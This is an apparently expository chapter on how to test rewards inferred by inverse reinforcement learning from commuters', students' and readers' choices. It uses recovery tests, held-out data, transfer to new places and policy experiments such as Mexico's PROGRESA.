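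## Testing an inferred reward

An analyst can't observe a commuter's true reward, so the inferred one has to be tested indirectly. The easiest test is to simulate choices from known weights and see whether the method recovers those weights. A harder test is to predict real sequences that were held back from the fitting. Predicting behaviour in a new place or group is harder still, and the hardest test is to predict what people do after a real change in prices, rules or roads. Each harder test can expose errors that the easier ones miss.

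### Recovering known weights

In a recovery test, the analyst picks θ, simulates people's choices under it, estimates θ from those choices and compares the estimate with the original. This catches programming mistakes, samples that are too small and weights that the data can't determine.

The test is particularly useful when the analyst suspects that some options are nested, as with the commuter who can either take the ring road or cross the bridge and then choose between two streets.

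1. Simulate her choices with nesting. She has a weight of −0.1 per minute and no liking for any particular road, and the scale is 1 at the first junction and 0.5 at the fork after the bridge. On a third of mornings all three paths take equally long, on a third one of the streets takes 10 minutes longer, and on a third the ring road does.
2. Fit one model with a separate scale at the fork and one without. Give both a weight on time and a constant for the ring road.
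3. Compare the weights, preferably as ratios, because the two models may measure utility against different amounts of noise.
4. Close one street and compare the predictions with what the simulated commuter does.
5. Repeat everything with a true scale of 1 at the fork. If the nested model still finds nesting, its estimates from real data mean little.

With a very large simulated sample, the first four steps give these results:

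| | Fitted with nesting | Fitted without |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on time, per minute | −0.100 | −0.128 |
| Constant for the ring road | 0 | 0.35 |
| Average of −ln P(chosen path), held-out mornings | 1.008 | 1.017 |
| Mornings on which she takes the predicted path | 43% | 43% |
| Predicted ring-road share after one street closes | 50% | 59% |

The model with nesting recovers the true reward. The model without nesting produces a spurious preference for the ring road worth 2.7 minutes of travel and mispredicts the effect of the closure, yet its held-out scores are almost as good. Both models give the highest probability to the same path every morning, so their accuracy is identical. A likelihood-ratio test would need about 450 mornings to detect the nesting 80 per cent of the time.

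Tran and colleagues also recommend a duplication test, which needs no new data. The analyst adds an exact copy of one street to the fitted model. When all paths take equally long, the ring road's share should stay at 41 per cent, but it falls to 32 per cent without nesting. Even with nesting it falls to 37 per cent, because a scale of 0.5 describes streets that are similar but not identical.

If the simulated people belong to several groups, the method may return the groups in any order. econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, which simulates two groups of readers who can read on, wait or quit, therefore warns users to match the estimated groups to the true ones before comparing weights. When the reward is a flexible function, comparing it with the true reward entry by entry can also mislead, because a shaping term changes the entries but not the behaviour. It is more informative to compare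 the policies that the two rewards produce, including under changed transition probabilities.

A successful recovery shows only that the method works on people who behave like the simulated ones. The analyst can make the test harder by simulating commuters who have habits or don't know about the back road, and then fitting the usual model anyway.

### Predicting held-out sequences

Most studies fit the model to some of the recorded sequences and score it on the rest. This test can show that something is wrong with the model, but a good score is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

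Rewards that differ only by a shaping term, such as a liking for the riverside and a liking for the road that leads there, give every held-out trip the same probability and so get the same score. Even when two rewards give different probabilities, as in the recovery test above, their scores can differ too little to notice.

How researchers split the data can also inflate the score. If they assign trips to the training and test sets at random, the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both. A model that has memorised a driver's usual way home will then do well without having learned anything about the driver's preferences. Tran and colleagues therefore advise holding out all the trips for some travellers, destinations or periods.

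In the Pittsburgh taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues, the model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the measure. Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths, but that figure is the average share of the distance driven that the model's most likely route matched. A model that got four fifths of every trip right would score 80 per cent on distance without predicting a single complete path. In the Pittsburgh results, the predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on only 53 per cent of trips. The learned preferences added only 7 points to the score of the fastest route, so most of the score is due to there being few sensible ways to cross a city.

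The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Its road graphs have hundreds of millions of states, so the team compressed the graph and divided the work among separate models for different regions. The reported gain of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality is a relative increase in how often the recommended route matched the one the traveller took. If the older method had matched 50 trips in 100, a gain of 16 per cent would raise that to 58. The gain doesn't measure minutes saved or whether travellers were happier with their routes.

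This is a sensible measure for a company that wants to recommend routes people will accept, but it is weaker evidence about what people value. Tran and colleagues point out that a platform selected the observed routes, so they may not reveal the population's preferences. For example, a driver who follows an app's directions without thinking produces a trip that seems to confirm whatever reward the app already uses.

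### Making a deep model readable

A reader can check the weights of a linear reward for absurd signs or trade-offs, but can't check a neural network's weights this way. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting a simple model to the network's choices, a technique called *knowledge distillation*.

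One study uses data from a travel survey in Singapore. It divides the day into short intervals, such as 15 minutes, in which a person either continues the current activity or starts to travel. The state includes the time, the current activity and how long it has lasted, the number of activities so far, and the time since the person left home. After training policy and reward networks with adversarial IRL, the researchers fit a logit to the policy network's probabilities, which contain more information than the recorded choices. For example, the survey might record only that someone went shopping, while the network might assign probabilities of 60 per cent to shopping, 30 per cent to going home and 10 per cent to working.

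The resulting weights are readable, but they describe the policy, not the reward. They can show which factors are associated with a choice and how groups of people differ, but reading them as preferences would repeat the static model's mistake about the evening course.

Liang and colleagues interpret the reward network separately, by adding up its output over sequences of activities. Whole days are safer to compare than single activities. A shaping term can easily change whether an hour of shopping seems better than an hour at home, but it adds the same amount to the totals for any two days that begin and end in the same states, so it can't change which of those days ranks higher.

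### New places and new people

A reward that captures lasting preferences should still predict people's choices when the setting changes. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) tested this with taxi trips in Shanghai. Its adversarial model lets the reward for a road depend on the driver's destination. The model predicted routes better than standard discrete-choice models and imitation methods, including for destinations absent from the training data.

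Predicting trips to new destinations is harder than predicting more trips to familiar ones, but the city, the roads and the traffic rules stayed the same. Rawat and Rust say the method succeeded partly because transitions on a road network are certain. They also note that the goal was to match recorded trips, not to predict the effects of a change. A stricter test would also exclude the roads near the new destinations, or use a different city.

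Researchers can test larger changes with simulated robots. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a four-legged robot after it had learned to walk. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, failed completely. The robot learned a new crawling gait with the reward from adversarial IRL. This is good evidence that a reward can transfer where a copied policy can't, though the demonstrator was an artificial agent rather than a person with habits and mistaken beliefs.

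The new setting can also be a later period. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, describe how Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of occupational choice to young American men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their jobs at 27 to 44. It forecast white-collar employment better than a model without preferences did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which people ignore the future made forecasts that weren't credible. Todd and Wolpin consider this kind of test informative but not very good at separating models, because careers follow strong age trends and any model with those trends built in will get much of the forecast right.

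A failed transfer is hard to interpret. If weights estimated in Leeds predict choices in Bristol badly, the reward may be wrong, people in Bristol may have different tastes, or the unseen factors there may have a larger scale. Comparing ratios of weights between the two cities helps identify a difference in scale, but it can't distinguish a wrong reward from different tastes.

### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

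The most convincing tests fit the model only to data from before a change, then compare its predictions with what people do afterwards. Todd and Wolpin describe an early example, a 1992 study by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise. A firm's pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65, and in 1982 the firm offered those over 55 a bonus to retire. A forward-looking model fitted only to data from before 1982 predicted the response better than a statistical model without preferences.

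Todd and Wolpin's own test used a larger change. In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor families whose children attended school at least 85 per cent of the time. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 rural villages to receive the payments and 186 as controls. Payments began in autumn 1998 and averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of family income. Todd and Wolpin estimated preferences from 1,362 landless households in the control villages and 1,949 in the villages assigned to receive payments. For the second group, they used only data from before the payments began.

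None of these families had received a subsidy, and schooling had no tuition fee, so the data contained no variation in its price. But a child at school can't earn a wage. Todd and Wolpin explain with a simple model how wages can take the place of prices. Suppose that the value of a year of schooling to parents, measured in pesos, follows a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation σ. If the child could earn w, the probability of attending school is

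P(school) = Φ((α − w)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A subsidy of b has the same effect as a wage that is lower by b, so the probability becomes Φ((α − w + b)/σ). For example, if 69 per cent of children attend where they could earn 6,000 pesos a year and 50 per cent attend where they could earn 7,000, then α is about 7,000 and σ about 2,000. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos should therefore raise attendance in the second group from 50 to 84 per cent.

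In the full model, which is forward-looking, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, works (from age 12) or stays at home. The model includes three types of family, with different lasting tastes and earnings. The surveys record wages only for children who work. In the model, the average wage offer is about a third of what those children earn on average. To help separate wages from tastes, the model assumes that distance from a city affects what children can earn but not how much parents value their schooling. This assumption is debatable, because parents near a city may also see more jobs for educated people.

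The model fit the estimation data well but imperfectly. Boys' attendance dropped by 9.2 per cent between the ages of 11 and 12, while the model predicted a drop of 11.8 per cent. The model also overstated the wages of working girls by 28 per cent. Todd and Wolpin regard a good fit to the same data as weak evidence because they chose the exact form of the utility function partly for its fit.

Todd and Wolpin then added the subsidy to the families' budgets, solved the model again and compared the predicted change in attendance with the experimental result. The experiment had raised enrolment mainly among children aged 12 to 15, by similar amounts for girls and boys. They report that the predictions were close to the experimental results.

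This is strong evidence for two reasons. Random assignment makes the two groups of villages alike on average, so a difference in tastes can't explain the model's success or failure. The programme was also new, so the model could not extend an earlier trend. The success also supports the assumption that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago let the two have different effects in their own model of PROGRESA, but they needed data from after the programme started.

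However, Todd and Wolpin could have known the programme's effects when they made their forecast, because other researchers had estimated them by 2000, two years before the first version of the paper. The control families might also have expected to join the programme later and changed their behaviour in advance. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this and found that the model fitted 1998 about as well as 1997, when no family could have expected to join.

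The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), uses the model to evaluate programmes that Mexico had not tried. It finds that a different schedule of payments would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment lends credibility to this recommendation and to the model's forecasts of how many children families will eventually have, but it doesn't test either.

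### Serialised fiction and the decision to quit

Online platforms often change their rules, which makes similar tests possible. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017), for example, models how people work through lectures and quizzes on Coursera, and tests its predictions on data from after Coursera began releasing all of a course's content at once.

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applies adversarial IRL to 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialised fiction platform. A reader can pay for the next episode, wait for free access or quit the series. The model allows for groups of readers with different preferences.

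Quitting serves as the anchor action. Besides fixing the reward for quitting at zero, the study sets h, adversarial IRL's term for the value of a state, to zero in the state that follows, because nothing more happens there. The value of an episode, h(s), is then −ln π(quit|s), as in the earlier example of two serials, and the reward for reading, g, is what remains:

g(s, read) = ln π(read|s) + h(s) − γh(s′).

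Suppose readers can only read on or quit, 30 per cent quit at this episode and 40 per cent at the next, and γ = 0.9. Then h is 1.20 now and 0.92 at the next episode, and the reward for reading is −0.36 + 1.20 − 0.82 = 0.02. People keep reading almost entirely because of what they expect later. An analyst who ignored the future would estimate the reward at 0.85.

Quitting is a more natural anchor than most because the reader leaves the series for good, but the assumption requires quitting to be worth the same at every episode. Someone who stops at a cliffhanger may keep wondering what happened, and the model would count this discomfort as enjoyment of the next episode. This error would not affect a forecast for a price rise of known size, but it might affect one for shorter waiting times, because those change the transitions.

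The study finds that two groups of readers, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. In its simulations, giving readers free access can increase their later purchases, and changing the delay before free access can shift reading towards paid episodes.

Rawat and Rust cite this study and Todd and Wolpin's as cases where a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group behaved in a field experiment. But this study's abstract mentions no experiment, and the pricing results it reports come from simulations, so Todd and Wolpin's Mexican study is the clearer example of a successful test.

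A separate study by Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir has suitable data for such a test. It covers cuts in waiting times across 10,000 series and more than a million users of an American fiction platform. Shorter waits increased reading overall. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading. This reduction was smaller for series with strong cliffhangers. An analyst could fit a reward to records from before the cuts and check whether it predicts this pattern.

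### Judging a published reward

Transport supplies many of the examples in this literature, but its models are rarely tested against real changes. Many of them may be right about what travellers value, but few have been tested in a way that could show it. Tran and colleagues reviewed work up to August 2026 and found the strongest evidence for planning on large networks, rewards that depend on context, inference from incomplete trips and the generation of daily schedules. They found much less on responses to actual interventions and on transfer between networks. None of the twelve representative studies in their table predicted behaviour after a real policy change.

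A reader can learn a lot about a published reward by checking the following points.

- **The assumptions behind the numbers.** Look for the choice set, the discount factor and whatever fixes the level of the reward, such as an anchor action. If the researchers never varied them, the standard errors understate the uncertainty.
- **A recovery test on realistic data.** The simulated sample should be about as large as the real one and contain the same kind of overlap between options.
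- **How they split the data.** A random split of trips says little about new travellers or destinations.
- **The baseline.** Check what a simple rule such as "take the fastest route" scores, and whether the competing models had the same information. A neural network that knows the weather and each driver's history should beat a logit that doesn't.
- **What the score counts.** Overlap in distance, exact matches and the probability of the chosen route can give very different impressions of the same model.
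- **Similar options.** Adding a copy of an option shouldn't draw many people away from the others.
- **Reward or policy.** Weights from a logit fitted to a deep model's choices describe behaviour, including the effect of expected future rewards.
- **A prediction made without refitting.** If the researchers re-estimated the model after the change, they showed that it can describe the new behaviour, not that it could have predicted it.
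- **Reactions by other people.** A toll that moves thousands of drivers also changes travel times, so a forecast that holds traffic fixed can fail even with the right reward.
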